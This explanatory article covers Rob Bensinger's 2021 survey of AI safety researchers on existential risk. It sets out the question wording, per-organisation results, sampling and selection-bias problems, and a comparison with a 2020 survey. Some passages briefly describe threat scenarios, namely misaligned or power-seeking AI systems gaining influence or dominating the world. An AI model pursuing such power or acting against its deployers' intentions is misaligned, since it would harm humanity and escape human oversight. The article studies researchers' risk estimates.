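# Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey of AI safety researchers on existential risk

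## Why was the survey run, and who was asked?

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. On average, they gave about a 30% chance (median 20%) that the future will be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did not do enough technical AI safety research. They gave about a 40% chance (median 30%) that it will be drastically worse because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

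### Terms and organisations

An existential catastrophe, a concept from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. It includes some futures in which everyone survives, such as one where humanity uses AI so badly that it permanently falls very far short of what it could have achieved. People dispute how much loss counts as drastic. Bensinger had this concept in mind when he wrote his two questions, though neither uses the word "catastrophe". In the comments under *Existential risk from AI survey results*, the copy of his results on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, he explained that his wording partly mirrors Bostrom's definition and that every respondent saw the title "Existential risk from AI" on the form.

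Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or deployers intended. Technical AI safety research is on how to make highly capable AI systems reliably produce good long-term outcomes, for example how to train a model not to deceive its users. Strategy research is on the governance of advanced AI and how its development may go, for example whether governments could agree to slow a race between AI companies. Many people do some of each.

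The headline includes both a mean and a median. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, and the median is the middle answer when they are sorted. If five people answer 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 95%, the median is 20% but the mean is 32%, because the one very high answer raises it. Several of Bensinger's respondents answered above 90%, so the gap between the two averages is large here too.

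He approached people at six organisations, some of which have since closed or changed their names:

- MIRI had worked since the early 2000s on how to keep very capable AI systems under control, and its staff had a reputation for pessimism. It has since moved most of its effort from technical research to public communication and policy.
- OpenAI, the San Francisco company that later released ChatGPT, started as a nonprofit in 2015. Its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation in 2025.
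- DeepMind was the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Google merged it with another of its research groups in 2023, and it is now Google DeepMind.
- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was Bostrom's research centre at the University of Oxford. It closed in April 2024.
- The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded in 2016.
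- Open Philanthropy was a large grant-maker and a major funder of AI safety work, including work at several of the other organisations on this list. It took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

### A prediction, a draft report and a bet

The survey grew out of an argument about what AI safety researchers believe. In September 2017, Bensinger wrote down a guess that 80% or more of the safety researchers at five organisations (MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind) would see a greater than 10% chance that the future will permanently lose a drastic amount of its value because at least one technical problem in AI safety goes unsolved. He based this on private correspondence with researchers, and in particular on discussion with one person outside MIRI whose judgement he trusted.

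This prediction is about how many researchers would give answers above a threshold, and it sets no date for the catastrophe. It would be correct even if four fifths of them answered only 11%, though Bensinger expected many answers to be considerably higher.

Bensinger was bothered at the time by a figure from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social impact. In 2017 its summary of AI risk put the chance of a severe, even existential, catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years at between 1% and 10%. Bensinger understood this to be the team's own view, formed after talking to experts, and he complained to them about it. If most specialists put the risk above 10%, the range leaves out the majority view of the field, and a reader choosing a career couldn't tell that from the summary.

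The prediction might have stayed in an old comment thread if not for Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. On 28 April 2021 Carlsmith (2021), in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, asked for feedback on a long analysis of one particular danger, namely that misaligned AI systems seek power over people and get it. Carlsmith split the argument into six premises, gave each a probability, and arrived at about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070. He called the number highly unstable. When he fed in low-end and high-end values for the premises, the result ran from about 0.1% to about 40%. (He later raised his own estimate to more than 10%.)

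Bensinger replied on the EA Forum two days later that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which he thought was far too confident. His first guess was that the disagreement came from the "multiple-stage fallacy". Splitting a claim into many steps and multiplying middling probabilities for each gives a small number for almost any claim, and this is especially misleading if the event could happen without some of the steps. Carlsmith answered that leaving a claim whole can also mislead, by hiding how many separate things must go right for it to be true. Gregory Lewis, another commenter, agreed with Carlsmith's method. He said good forecasters often work this way because people tend to overestimate the chance that something dramatic happens, and breaking the question down helps correct for that.

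A survey couldn't have settled that dispute, but it could check part of a broader complaint Bensinger had. He thought that people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had a record of understating AI risk in public. The 1–10% range was one of his examples. Another was a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, which put the chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) within 20 years at "at least 10%". That wording gives readers a lower bound without the actual estimate. Bensinger understood the social reasons for writing this way, since people don't like to sound alarmist about a strange new danger, and he compared the result to experts playing down their worries in the first weeks of COVID-19. He quoted his 2017 prediction as evidence that specialists were more worried than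 the public numbers suggested.

About six hours later, Rohin Shah asked whether Bensinger still stood by the claim and offered him a bet on it. Shah added that they would first have to agree on who counts as an AI safety researcher. He also doubted that the claim had been true in 2017, but he was less confident of that and saw no easy way to bet on it.

Shah was well placed to doubt the prediction. He was one of the field's better-known optimists and wrote a newsletter summarising its research. In an interview published as *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, while he was a doctoral student at CHAI, he had given a 90% chance that AI systems will be safe without additional intervention. By mid-June 2021 he worked at DeepMind, as he mentions in the newsletter issue *[AN #152]: How we've overestimated few-shot learning capabilities* (2021), so he had first-hand knowledge of two of the five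 organisations in the prediction.

Carlsmith was also sceptical. He had consulted a number of specialists for the report, and he wrote that Bensinger's picture of researchers outside MIRI was in some tension with the evidence he had. He also said he would like to see more public data. The estimates he could name from memory were 10% by 2100 from the philosopher Toby Ord, a median of 5% from a 2017 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, and 5% for extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100 from a 2008 FHI survey. These were a limited guide to what safety researchers thought in 2021, because Ord's figure was one person's opinion, Grace and her colleagues had polled machine learning researchers in general, and the FHI survey was 13 years old. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett had surveyed 75 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020 but had not yet published the results.

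On 1 May Bensinger reported in the thread that he and Shah were e-mailing and might check the claim with a survey. The survey opened two days later. Bensinger (2021) explains in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* that he had already been thinking about running something like it for a while. Only after the results were out did he mention another motive. He suspected that organisations, and different types of safety researcher, disagreed so much that any overall figure would depend heavily on who was asked.

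### Who received it

Bensinger first planned to ask only technical safety researchers at the five organisations in his prediction a single question, which would have been a fairly clean test. That question, Question 1, was about the harm from too little technical safety research, and its wording is close to that of the 2017 claim.

Bensinger widened the survey after two people made suggestions he thought were good. Shah suggested adding Open Philanthropy and including people who work on strategy and forecasting. Carl Shulman, a researcher long associated with FHI, proposed something like Question 2, about AI systems that do not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended. Shah, Shulman, and two well-known alignment researchers, Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger, commented on the phrasing. Bensinger did not take all of their advice and was sure that each of the four would have written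 a somewhat different survey.

The wider design gave a fuller picture of the field, at some cost to the original purpose. To check his prediction Bensinger now had to pick out the relevant people from a mixed group, and he could only do that with what they chose to reveal about themselves. The form had an optional field for affiliation, another for comments and objections, and two boxes to tick, one for people who had done a lot of technical safety research and one for people who had done a lot of governance or strategy work. Anyone who left the affiliation blank dropped out of the test. (Among those who remained, the share above 10% fell well short of 80%.)

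The survey ran from 3 to 26 May 2021. It reached people in two ways:

- Bensinger wrote directly to MIRI's research team, which came to 17 people, and to a group who had recently left OpenAI. Most of the names in that second group came from Beth Barnes, who then worked at OpenAI. Several senior researchers had left the company over the preceding winter, some of them to found Anthropic.
- At OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy he went through a representative, whom he asked to pass the survey to everyone there "who researches long-term AI topics" or had done a lot of such work in the past.

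The second route was slow, and some people did not get the survey until 17 May, nine days before it closed. It also left much to each representative's judgement, which is the main reason nobody knows exactly how many people were eligible. CHAI's representative gave a number from memory and thought it might be off by one or two. FHI's representative deliberately sent the survey widely, and guessed that five to eight recipients either would not consider themselves part of the intended audience or were people Bensinger would not want to count.

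The number of people surveyed is least certain for OpenAI. Barnes posted the survey in a Slack channel (a group chat) with 85 members and told them to reply only if they fitted Bensinger's description. The total of 117 includes her guess at how many of the 85 fitted it.

The survey received 44 replies from 117 recipients, a response rate of 38%. The true number of eligible people is uncertain, but if it were ten lower or ten higher, the rate would still be 41% or 35%. Because of this uncertainty, we can't say precisely which parts of the field had the chance to answer, which makes it harder to judge how well the 44 respondents represent everyone else.

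### Publication

In late May, before releasing the results, Bensinger posted *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* (2021), which described the questions and method so that readers could guess the answers. One commenter went through the organisations and predicted a mean of 14% and a median of 6% for Question 1. Both guesses were less than half the actual figures, even though the commenter had overestimated MIRI staff's share of the respondents.

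Bensinger published the results on 1 June 2021, on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. Shah posted the link in the thread under Carlsmith's report where the argument had started. Bensinger released the summary figures with a spreadsheet of the individual answers, after removing names, tidying the affiliations and shuffling the order. He did not plan to analyse the data himself and invited others to do so.

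Bensinger advised against drawing strong conclusions from the results because people's views on AI risk may have affected whether they replied. He also cautioned that means and medians leave out the respondents' caveats. Many wrote that their probabilities were uncertain or unstable, or that they might give a different number if they spent more time on the question.

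## What did the two questions mean, and what were the answers?

### The wording

For both questions, respondents estimated the probability that the future's overall value will be "drastically less than it could have been" because of a given cause. The cause is "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" in Question 1, and AI systems "not doing/optimizing" what the people deploying them "wanted/intended" in Question 2.

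The phrase "not doing enough" depends on what would be enough, and Bensinger set a very high standard in a note on the form. He asked respondents to compare our future with that of an otherwise similar world that puts a huge effort into technical safety research. In his example, people learn to copy human brains into software (whole-brain emulation) well before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work as well as a person. Ten thousand top researchers, well managed and coordinated, then work on technical safety for 200 subjective years, while nothing else about the world changes. The years are subjective because software brains could run faster than biological ones, so the work might take far fewer than 200 calendar years.

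This comes to two million researcher-years. The 117 or so people Bensinger surveyed would need about 17,000 years to do as much work.

A catastrophe counts towards Question 1 only if this enormous effort would have prevented it, no matter how large a role AI played. Bensinger also ruled out comparing our world with one where God hands humanity a perfect program, a standard by which almost any real future would look terrible.

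When Bensinger posted the question's wording on LessWrong in *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, one reader objected that it was odd to call a catastrophe a result of too little research when better world governance could also prevent it. Another agreed, and wrote that the note had completely changed how they understood the question and what they would answer.

The objection is that "as a result of" can mean two things. Suppose faulty wiring burns down a house that had no sprinklers. Sprinklers would have saved it, but most people would still say the wiring was the cause. In his note, Bensinger explains that he is asking whether enough research would have prevented the loss, as sprinklers would have saved the house. Michael Aird, who kept a public database of existential risk estimates, had at first taken the question to be whether too little research would be the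 key reason for the loss, as the wiring was for the fire. His answer was 2.5% on that reading and 4% after the note.

Aird also doubted that the imagined world was coherent. In the EA Forum comments on *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, he argued that ten thousand able people would notice fairly early that the biggest remaining problems were not technical. They would drift into moral philosophy, political science and governance, and if told to stick to technical safety, they would do this other work anyway and disguise it as technical.

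### Why the two numbers can't be added

The same catastrophe can count under both questions, so adding the two answers can count it twice. For example, a misaligned AI might destroy humanity when a much larger research effort would have prevented it. One MIRI researcher answered 98% and 96%, which would add up to 194%. For someone who gave the two median answers, 20% and 30%, the chance of at least one of the two kinds of catastrophe is between 30% (if every Question 1 catastrophe is also a Question 2 catastrophe) and 50% (if none is).

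Each question covers cases that the other does not. If the company that builds AGI ignores the safety research, its AI may do things nobody wanted, even with ten thousand extra researchers working on safety. That outcome counts only under Question 2, and Bensinger had this kind of case in mind when he decided to ask both questions. A huge technical effort might also prevent some disasters in which AI systems do exactly as they are told or play no part, and those count only under Question 1.

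Neither answer is a person's total estimate of the risk from AI. If a dictator used perfectly obedient AI systems to take permanent control of the world, the AI would be doing what the person deploying it wanted, so this would fall outside Question 2. It would fall under Question 1 only if more technical research would have stopped the dictator. On a natural reading of Question 2, a respondent's estimate of total AI risk should therefore be at least as high as their answer to that question, and could be much higher. The questions also have no time limit, so a catastrophe in the year 2500 counts, whereas Carlsmith's 5% covered only the period up to 2070.

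### How respondents understood them

Of the 44 respondents, 43 gave a single number for each question. Twenty-nine gave Question 2 the higher number, nine gave both the same number, and five gave Question 1 the higher number. Many respondents explained their choices in comments, though Bensinger noticed that people with high estimates were much more likely to leave substantive comments.

The widest gap was 20% for Question 1 and 90% for Question 2. This respondent thought that technical safety research is necessary but not sufficient. Humanity also needs a major effort on a much broader "basket of things", so even the ten thousand researchers would often fail to save the day. A MIRI researcher who answered 26% and 66% listed ways this could happen:

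- Researchers solve the problem, but whoever builds the AI applies the solution badly or not at all.
- Safe systems are always less capable than unsafe ones, so competition pushes developers towards the unsafe ones.
- The problem has no solution.

Respondents disagreed about which question covered the risk that the people who build AGI might not do what the research recommends. A strategy researcher at FHI answered 10% and 12%, and explained that Question 2 was slightly higher because of this risk. A technical researcher at CHAI or Berkeley, who answered 68% and 63%, included it in Question 1. Some of the variation in the answers therefore comes from how respondents sorted possible futures between the questions, and two people with identical expectations could have given quite different numbers.

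The effect can be large, as it was for an OpenAI researcher who answered 15% to Question 1 and 30% to Question 2. This respondent assumed that the ten thousand researchers would finish their work and hand over a blueprint, which the people building AGI might or might not follow. If the researchers instead built the AGI themselves over those 200 years, the respondent would be much more optimistic about that world, and so would attribute more of the risk in ours to missing research. Their answer to Question 1 would then roughly double, to about the same as for Question 2.

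Respondents who gave a higher probability for Question 1 than for Question 2 had various reasons. One, who answered 10% and 5%, thought a massive research effort might also fix failures of coordination between people, even if it had to use technical means. Question 1 would then cover disasters such as nuclear war and climate change, which are not AI risks in the ordinary sense. This respondent had no real idea how likely research was to achieve this, and felt the 5% was much better grounded than the 10%. Another, who answered 73% and 70%, was thinking of AI dangers other than misalignment that have technical solutions.

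The 98% and 96% came from the MIRI researcher mentioned above. The two-point difference reflects a remote possibility that people deliberately salvage a small amount of value, orders of magnitude less than fully aligned AI would have given them. In that case the future is still drastically worse than it could have been with more research, but the AI does what its deployers wanted, so Question 2 does not apply. The researcher expected the deployers not to care much about safety, but still counted the resulting disaster as unintended because the deployers, at the back of their minds, would have expected something other than "instant death". If it did not count as unintended, the 96% would fall to about 85%.

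The hardest part to interpret was what counts as AI "not doing" what people wanted. An FHI strategy researcher answered 10% to Question 1 and 50% to Question 2, but said the 50% might include cases that fit the wording only trivially. Humanity may need advanced AI that broadly does what we want in order to get close to the best possible future. If nobody ever builds such a system, existing AI has in a sense failed to do what people wanted, but only because it was too weak. On the most plausible narrow reading, the researcher's answer to Question 2 would be more like 15%.

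Another FHI researcher pointed out that deployers may want things that are bad for the world, in which case the future could be better if the AI disobeys them. The researcher had answered 56% to what they took to be the intended question, about AI that systematically harms the future. Their answer to the literal question was 38%.

Only these three people gave a number for a different reading of Question 2, and each number was lower than the person's original answer. Substituting these numbers would lower the overall mean only from about 40% to 39%. But most respondents did not report how they had read the question, so the full effect of the wording could be larger.

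The 44th respondent gave ranges of 10% to 50% for Question 1 and 10% to 90% for Question 2, and called this a "conscientious semi-objection". Their probabilities kept moving within those ranges, and they had come to think that such numbers help people choose which cause to work on but don't help those directly trying to solve the problem. Bensinger excluded this respondent from his averages.

### How much loss is "drastic"?

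Neither question gives a figure for how much of the future's value has to be lost. After the results came out, a reader on the EA Forum asked whether "drastically less" meant a relative or an absolute loss. Every day that humanity delays settling the universe puts more stars permanently out of reach, so losing even a tiny fraction of the future's value can be an enormous loss in absolute terms. Bensinger replied that he meant a large relative loss, which was why he had written "overall".

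When the reader asked how large the loss had to be, Bensinger counted losing 10% of the future's potential value as an existential catastrophe, but not losing 0.1%, though he thought that would still be very bad. This is an unusually low bar. The year before, Aird had quoted Toby Ord's definition in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post for the research group Convergence Analysis. Ord leaves the threshold vague but requires that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". A future with 60% of its possible value would therefore be an existential catastrophe under Bensinger's definition but not under Ord's.

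Bensinger looked up Bostrom's later writing, concluded that Bostrom's concept was closer to Ord's than to his own, and decided it was perhaps just as well that he hadn't put his definition on the form. He still found it odd to say that losing 40% of the future is not an existential catastrophe. In his experience, distinguishing a 40% loss from a 0.4% loss was more useful than distinguishing it from a 90% loss.

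Philosophers have not settled on a figure since. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves proposes that, to qualify as an existential catastrophe, an event has to reduce the expected value of the future by a large fraction of what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable, and regards the vagueness as appropriate because the concept itself is vague.

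Bensinger argued that the exact threshold makes no difference for many AI catastrophe scenarios because they are so extreme. If AGI going wrong almost always means losing at least 98% of the future's value, it doesn't matter whether the threshold is 50% or 80%. This is convincing for respondents who were mainly thinking of a misaligned AI that kills everyone, but less so for those who were also thinking of milder outcomes. One respondent, who answered 20% to both questions, called "drastically less" confusing because it could cover a future that is far better than the present but could have been drastically better still. Their answer was a compromise between that reading and one limited to disasters, for which they would have given a lower number.

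Bensinger conceded that he might do it differently if he ran the survey again, and that a number would make it easier to calculate expected losses. The reader who raised the issue suggested asking the same people about several thresholds, such as 10%, 50% and 90%. This reader could imagine most safety researchers giving nearly the same answer each time, but could also imagine large differences.

### The results

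The table gives the averages for everyone and for each group, by the affiliation that respondents chose to declare.

| Group | Respondents | Question 1, mean | Question 1, median | Question 2, mean | Question 2, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 44 | 30% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| FHI | 10 | 19% | 10% | 27% | 15% |
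| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 16% | 17.5% | 35% | 42.5% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 13% | 12.5% | 21% | 26% |
| No affiliation given | 17 | 33% | 20% | 45% | 35% |

No respondent gave DeepMind as their affiliation. The 17 people who left that field blank may include some DeepMind researchers and some people who had recently left OpenAI.

Most of the groups are very small. The 39% average for CHAI and Berkeley on Question 1 comes from two people, who answered 10% and 68%, so it is far from both answers. MIRI's five answers to the same question ranged from 26% to 98%.

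Answers to both questions ranged from about 2% to 98%. The lowest pair, 1.9% and 2%, came from an OpenAI technical researcher who added that humans had around a 94% chance of achieving AGI, so they must have expected it to go well.

The overall mean for Question 1, about 30%, is a poor guide to what a typical respondent thought, and only one person gave that answer. Thirty-one people answered 30% or less, with a mean of 14%, and the other twelve answered 48% or more, with a mean of 71%.

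Technical researchers were more worried than strategy researchers. The 26 people who ticked only the technical box averaged 34% on Question 1 and 42% on Question 2, against 19% and 32% for the ten who ticked only the strategy box. The five MIRI respondents, who all ticked the technical box, account for part of this gap.

### Was the 2017 prediction right?

To check his prediction that at least 80% would answer above 10%, Bensinger left out respondents from Open Philanthropy, those who declared no affiliation, and those who ticked neither research box. Of the 19 who remained, 11 (58%) answered above 10%. Of the 15 who had ticked the technical research box, 10 (67%) did.

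He called the 58% "a far cry" from what he had predicted. He thought the shortfall was at least partly due to changes in the field since 2017, but that it also cast some doubt on the original claim. He thought he should have hedged more when he repeated that claim in 2021.

Bensinger's 2017 prediction failed because it required answers of more than 10%, and five of the 19 people answered exactly 10%. If he had written "at least 10%", 16 of the 19 (84%) would have met the condition and the prediction would have come true. All eight people who missed the threshold gave answers from 1% to 10%, the range in the 80,000 Hours summary he had complained about, though that summary was about a somewhat different risk and only the next 100 years.

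Nineteen people is also a small sample. A 95% Wilson interval is a standard way to show how far a sample's proportion could be from the true one by chance. The interval is about 36% to 77% for 11 out of 19, which just excludes the predicted 80%, and about 42% to 85% for 10 out of 15, which includes it. The calculation assumes that the respondents are a random sample from a large population and that they answered independently. But they chose whether to reply and whether to name their employer, and many of them were colleagues who discussed these questions together. The intervals therefore measure only chance variation and don't account for bias in who answered.

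### What readers had expected

The commenter Aird predicted a mean of 14% and a median of 6% for Question 1. In his forecast under *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, he guessed that MIRI staff would average 40% and everyone else about 7%. MIRI staff actually averaged 70%, and even the least worried group, OpenAI, averaged 13%.

Another reader guessed a mean for every organisation on both questions and was too low each time. The largest error was for Open Philanthropy on Question 2, where the reader guessed 8% and the result was about 35%. The reader later suspected that their own relative optimism had influenced the forecasts. A third reader, who spent less than half an hour forecasting, expected an average of around 20% on both questions with a wide spread of answers, and came closer than the other two.

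## Do the 44 answers represent AI safety researchers?

The averages in Bensinger's survey describe AI safety researchers in general only if selection bias is small. Selection bias is the error that arises when the people who answer a survey differ systematically from the group they are taken to represent. Two weeks after the results came out, Shah (2021), in *[AN #152]: How we've overestimated few-shot learning capabilities*, called the numbers "ridiculously non-robust" and warned of "tons of selection biases". He didn't estimate the size of these biases, but rough figures are possible for some of them.

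### The people who did not reply

About 73 of the roughly 117 recipients did not answer. The table shows what the overall means would be under different guesses about their average answer. It leaves out the respondent who gave only ranges.

| Average answer of the 73 | Question 1, mean for all recipients | Question 2, mean for all recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 18% |
| 10% | 17% | 21% |
| 20% | 24% | 27% |
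| 40% | 36% | 40% |
| 60% | 49% | 53% |

If the 73 people who didn't respond had averaged 10% on Question 2, the mean for all 117 would be about 21%, roughly half the published 40%. That guess is plausible, since the median answers from FHI respondents were 10% on Question 1 and 15% on Question 2.

The median for all recipients is even less certain, because most of them did not reply. If all 73 non-respondents had given the same answer, whether 1% or 99%, that answer would have been the median regardless of what the other 44 said.

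The recipients disagreed widely about Question 1, and selection bias can't have created that disagreement. Whatever the 73 who didn't respond think, twelve people, about a tenth of everyone who received the survey, answered 48% or more, and at least eight others answered 10% or less.

Non-response causes an error in the mean equal to the share of people who did not reply multiplied by the difference between the average respondent and the average non-respondent. In the 10% example, that is 63% of a 30-point difference, or 19 points. A response rate of 38% is fairly good for this kind of survey. AI Impacts, a research group that polls machine learning researchers, got 17% in 2022, and its *FAQ* on methods cites another survey of researchers that got 4%. At 4%, the same 30-point difference would produce a 29-point error.

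There is little evidence on whether the 73 people who didn't reply were less worried. Respondents with high estimates commented more, and if worried people were also more eager to reply, the published averages are too high. But the survey had only two main questions, and Bensinger thought one this short might attract people who were busier or less interested in the topic, which would reduce the bias.

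Bensinger also compared response rates by the date people received the survey. About 30% of those who got it on 3–4 May replied, compared with 29% for 10 May and 28% for 15–17 May. These figures exclude anyone who replied without giving an affiliation. The late start at some organisations seems to have had little effect on the response rate, but we can't tell from this whether optimists and pessimists replied at different rates.

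### How much MIRI matters

MIRI's staff gave much higher answers than anyone else, so the averages depend on how many of them replied. MIRI staff made up 15% of the recipients (17 of about 117) and 19% of the respondents who declared an affiliation (5 of 27). A proportionate share would have been four.

In the comments under *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, Bensinger gave the results for the 22 people who named a different organisation. On Question 1, their mean answer was 18.7% and their median was 10%. On Question 2, their mean was 27.8% and their median was 26%.

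These figures are far below the overall averages, partly because they exclude MIRI staff and partly because they exclude the 17 people who left their affiliation blank, who averaged 33% and 45% on the two questions. Removing only the five people who said they worked at MIRI lowers the overall averages to about 25% and 35%.

Some of the 17 may work at MIRI too. If MIRI staff average 80% on Question 2, whether or not they are in this group, and everyone else averages 27.8%, five MIRI staff among the 17 would be enough to explain the group's high average. That would mean 10 of the 17 people at MIRI who received the survey replied, compared with about a third of everyone else. This is possible, but the group could also include worried people who had just left OpenAI, or staff elsewhere who did not want their employer's name next to a high estimate.

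Even under that assumption, reducing the weight of MIRI's answers to 15%, its share of recipients, would lower the mean on Question 2 only from 40% to about 35%. Leaving MIRI out altogether shows how much the result depends on one organisation, but it doesn't correct for bias, because MIRI's researchers were part of the field.

A LessWrong commenter on *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* suspected that some of the highest answers came from misreading the question. These respondents may have estimated how likely a catastrophe is if humanity does too little research, without allowing for the chance that it does enough. For example, someone who sees a 50% chance of too little research, and a 90% chance of catastrophe in that case, should answer 45% but would answer 90% on this misreading. Another commenter knew at least one person in the field who held such a high estimate, and expected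 that the respondents had meant what they wrote. The MIRI researcher who answered 98% and 96% certainly seems to have meant it, since they carefully explained the two-point difference.

### Bensinger's influence on the answers

Respondents knew that the survey came from Bensinger, who worked at MIRI and was known to think the risk is high. He noted that both facts might have affected the results. In the thread under Carlsmith's report, he had put the probability that AI will bring about an existential catastrophe above 95% if two conditions hold. The first AI systems that can match top human thinkers in at least two unrelated hard sciences must be about as opaque as the best models of 2020, and nothing must have upended the world order by then.

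Respondents may have shaded their answers towards what they thought Bensinger wanted to hear (social desirability bias), which would raise their risk estimates. Bensinger removed respondents' names before publishing the data, so at least some had told him who they were, and they probably felt more pressure than they would have in an anonymous survey.

He also raised the possibility of anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have recently seen. The direction of this effect is harder to guess, because anyone following the thread had seen Bensinger's figures as well as Carlsmith's 5% and the 1–10% range from 80,000 Hours.

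Nobody sent the same questions to a similar group under someone else's name, so there is no direct measure of either effect. If Bensinger's influence raised every answer by a quarter, the mean on Question 2 would have been 32% without it.

### The August 2020 survey

The closest thing to an independent check is the survey that Clarke, Carlier and Schuett ran nine months earlier. They sent it to 135 researchers and 75 replied, a response rate of 56%. Their main aim was to learn which kinds of AI catastrophe researchers find most likely. They asked people to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and to divide the probability among "other scenarios" and these five:

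- One AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and these fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
- Developments in AI worsen a war between humans.
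- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

The median answers were between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios". Respondents disagreed strongly, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. They were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The organisers separately asked how likely an existential catastrophe due to AI is in the first place:

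| Condition | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| At any time | 23% | 10% |
| Within the next 50 years | 12% | 5% |
| With no further safety or governance work by people aligned with effective altruism and related movements | 32% | 25% |

The 23% should have been higher than Bensinger's averages, because the definition was much broader. It covered misuse, wars, and futures in which humanity survives but makes poor use of AI. The organisers also meant it to include a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AGI would have prevented if anyone had built one in time, though they weren't sure respondents had read it that way. Yet Bensinger's respondents gave an average of 40% on Question 2.

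The gap is wider if we count only the scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control of the future. The median respondent in August 2020 gave the three such scenarios a total of 50%. Half of the 23% mean is about 12%, less than a third of Bensinger's 40%. This figure is rough because it multiplies a mean by a median, and because some of the "other scenarios" may also involve misalignment.

Chance explains little of the 17-point gap between the means. Even if individual answers in both surveys had a standard deviation of 30 points, which is a very wide spread, the means of two samples of these sizes from the same population would typically differ by about 6 points.

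One of the organisers suggested that MIRI's share of respondents was part of the reason for the gap. One of the 43 people who declared an affiliation in August 2020 worked at MIRI (2%), compared with 5 of 27 (19%) in Bensinger's survey. But removing declared MIRI staff doesn't close the gap. The 22 people from other organisations still averaged 27.8% on Question 2, which covers a narrower set of catastrophes than the 23% does. Their median was 26%, more than twice the 10% from August 2020. Including the people who left their affiliation blank raises the mean to about 35%.

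The surveys also covered different organisations. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett approached MIRI, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy, as Bensinger did, but not OpenAI or DeepMind. They added some independent researchers and eight other organisations, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Montreal AI institute Mila. Bensinger had expected these differences to matter more than MIRI on its own. However, the OpenAI respondents averaged 21% on Question 2, so including them lowered his result. His 16 respondents from FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy, which both surveys covered, averaged about 30%. The choice of organisations could explain the gap only if people at the eight others were a good deal less worried.

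Clarke and his colleagues asked people to answer if they had taken time to form their own views on existential risk from AI, while Bensinger asked people to answer if they researched long-term AI topics. He guessed that his group therefore had more alignment researchers who had not thought much about forecasting, and that theirs had more people who had made a careful estimate but mainly worked on something else, such as biosecurity. He thought their criterion was perhaps more natural than his.

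Wording may have contributed to the gap. The organiser who commented on it thought that "drastically less than it could have been" sounds more likely than "existential catastrophe", even though the two should mean nearly the same thing. Some people may also have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, even though the form defined the term.

The surveys also had different answer formats. Bensinger let people write any number, whereas the August 2020 form had a menu of 33 options from 0.0001% to 100%. Fourteen options were below 10%, two were above 90%, and the middle option was 20%. Bensinger argued that respondents take so many fine gradations at the low end as a sign that a low answer is normal. The menu also started with the lowest numbers, but he doubted that this mattered much.

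The organiser thought several of these causes combined, which seems right. MIRI's share accounts for a good part of the difference in means. It can't account for much of the difference in medians, because leaving out both MIRI and the undeclared respondents lowers Bensinger's median on Question 2 only from 30% to 26%. Something must have affected more typical respondents too, and the answer menu and the wording are plausible causes. Giving half of a group the menu and the other half an empty box would test the menu's effect.

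### Are public estimates too low?

Aird compared the results with about 15 earlier estimates in his database, and they ranked roughly fourth highest. This surprised him, because many of the earlier estimates came from people at the same organisations, and he had expected the average of 44 people's answers to fall near the middle.

Bensinger initially guessed that the database was skewed because optimists are more willing to publish a number. He argued that pessimists may not want to sound alarmist, and may also fear causing a panic that makes the situation worse, for example by encouraging a race to build AI. And since few people had published any estimate, a handful of early optimists could by chance have influenced the estimates that followed.

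Aird found some pressure of this kind plausible, but he argued that if people hide high estimates only in public, anonymous surveys should produce high numbers. Three earlier anonymous surveys had lower averages on broadly similar questions: the 2008 FHI survey, the 2017 survey of machine learning researchers by Grace and colleagues, and the August 2020 survey. He concluded that something about Bensinger's survey had probably attracted people with high estimates or encouraged high answers, though he couldn't say what.

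Another commenter thought that only the August 2020 survey was relevant counter-evidence, since the 2008 one was old and machine learning researchers reason quite differently about these questions. The commenter had taken the August 2020 survey and recalled feeling uneasy about answering 65% when they expected many respected colleagues to say 10%. They gave their real number anyway, but others may not have. They also suspected that less expert respondents defer to what they think is the expert consensus, so any understatement of the risk in public would also lower the estimates in anonymous surveys.

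Aird's objection weakens Bensinger's explanation but doesn't refute it. Pessimists may well keep quiet in public, but that can't explain why one survey produced much higher risk estimates than another when both withheld respondents' names.

### Who becomes a safety researcher?

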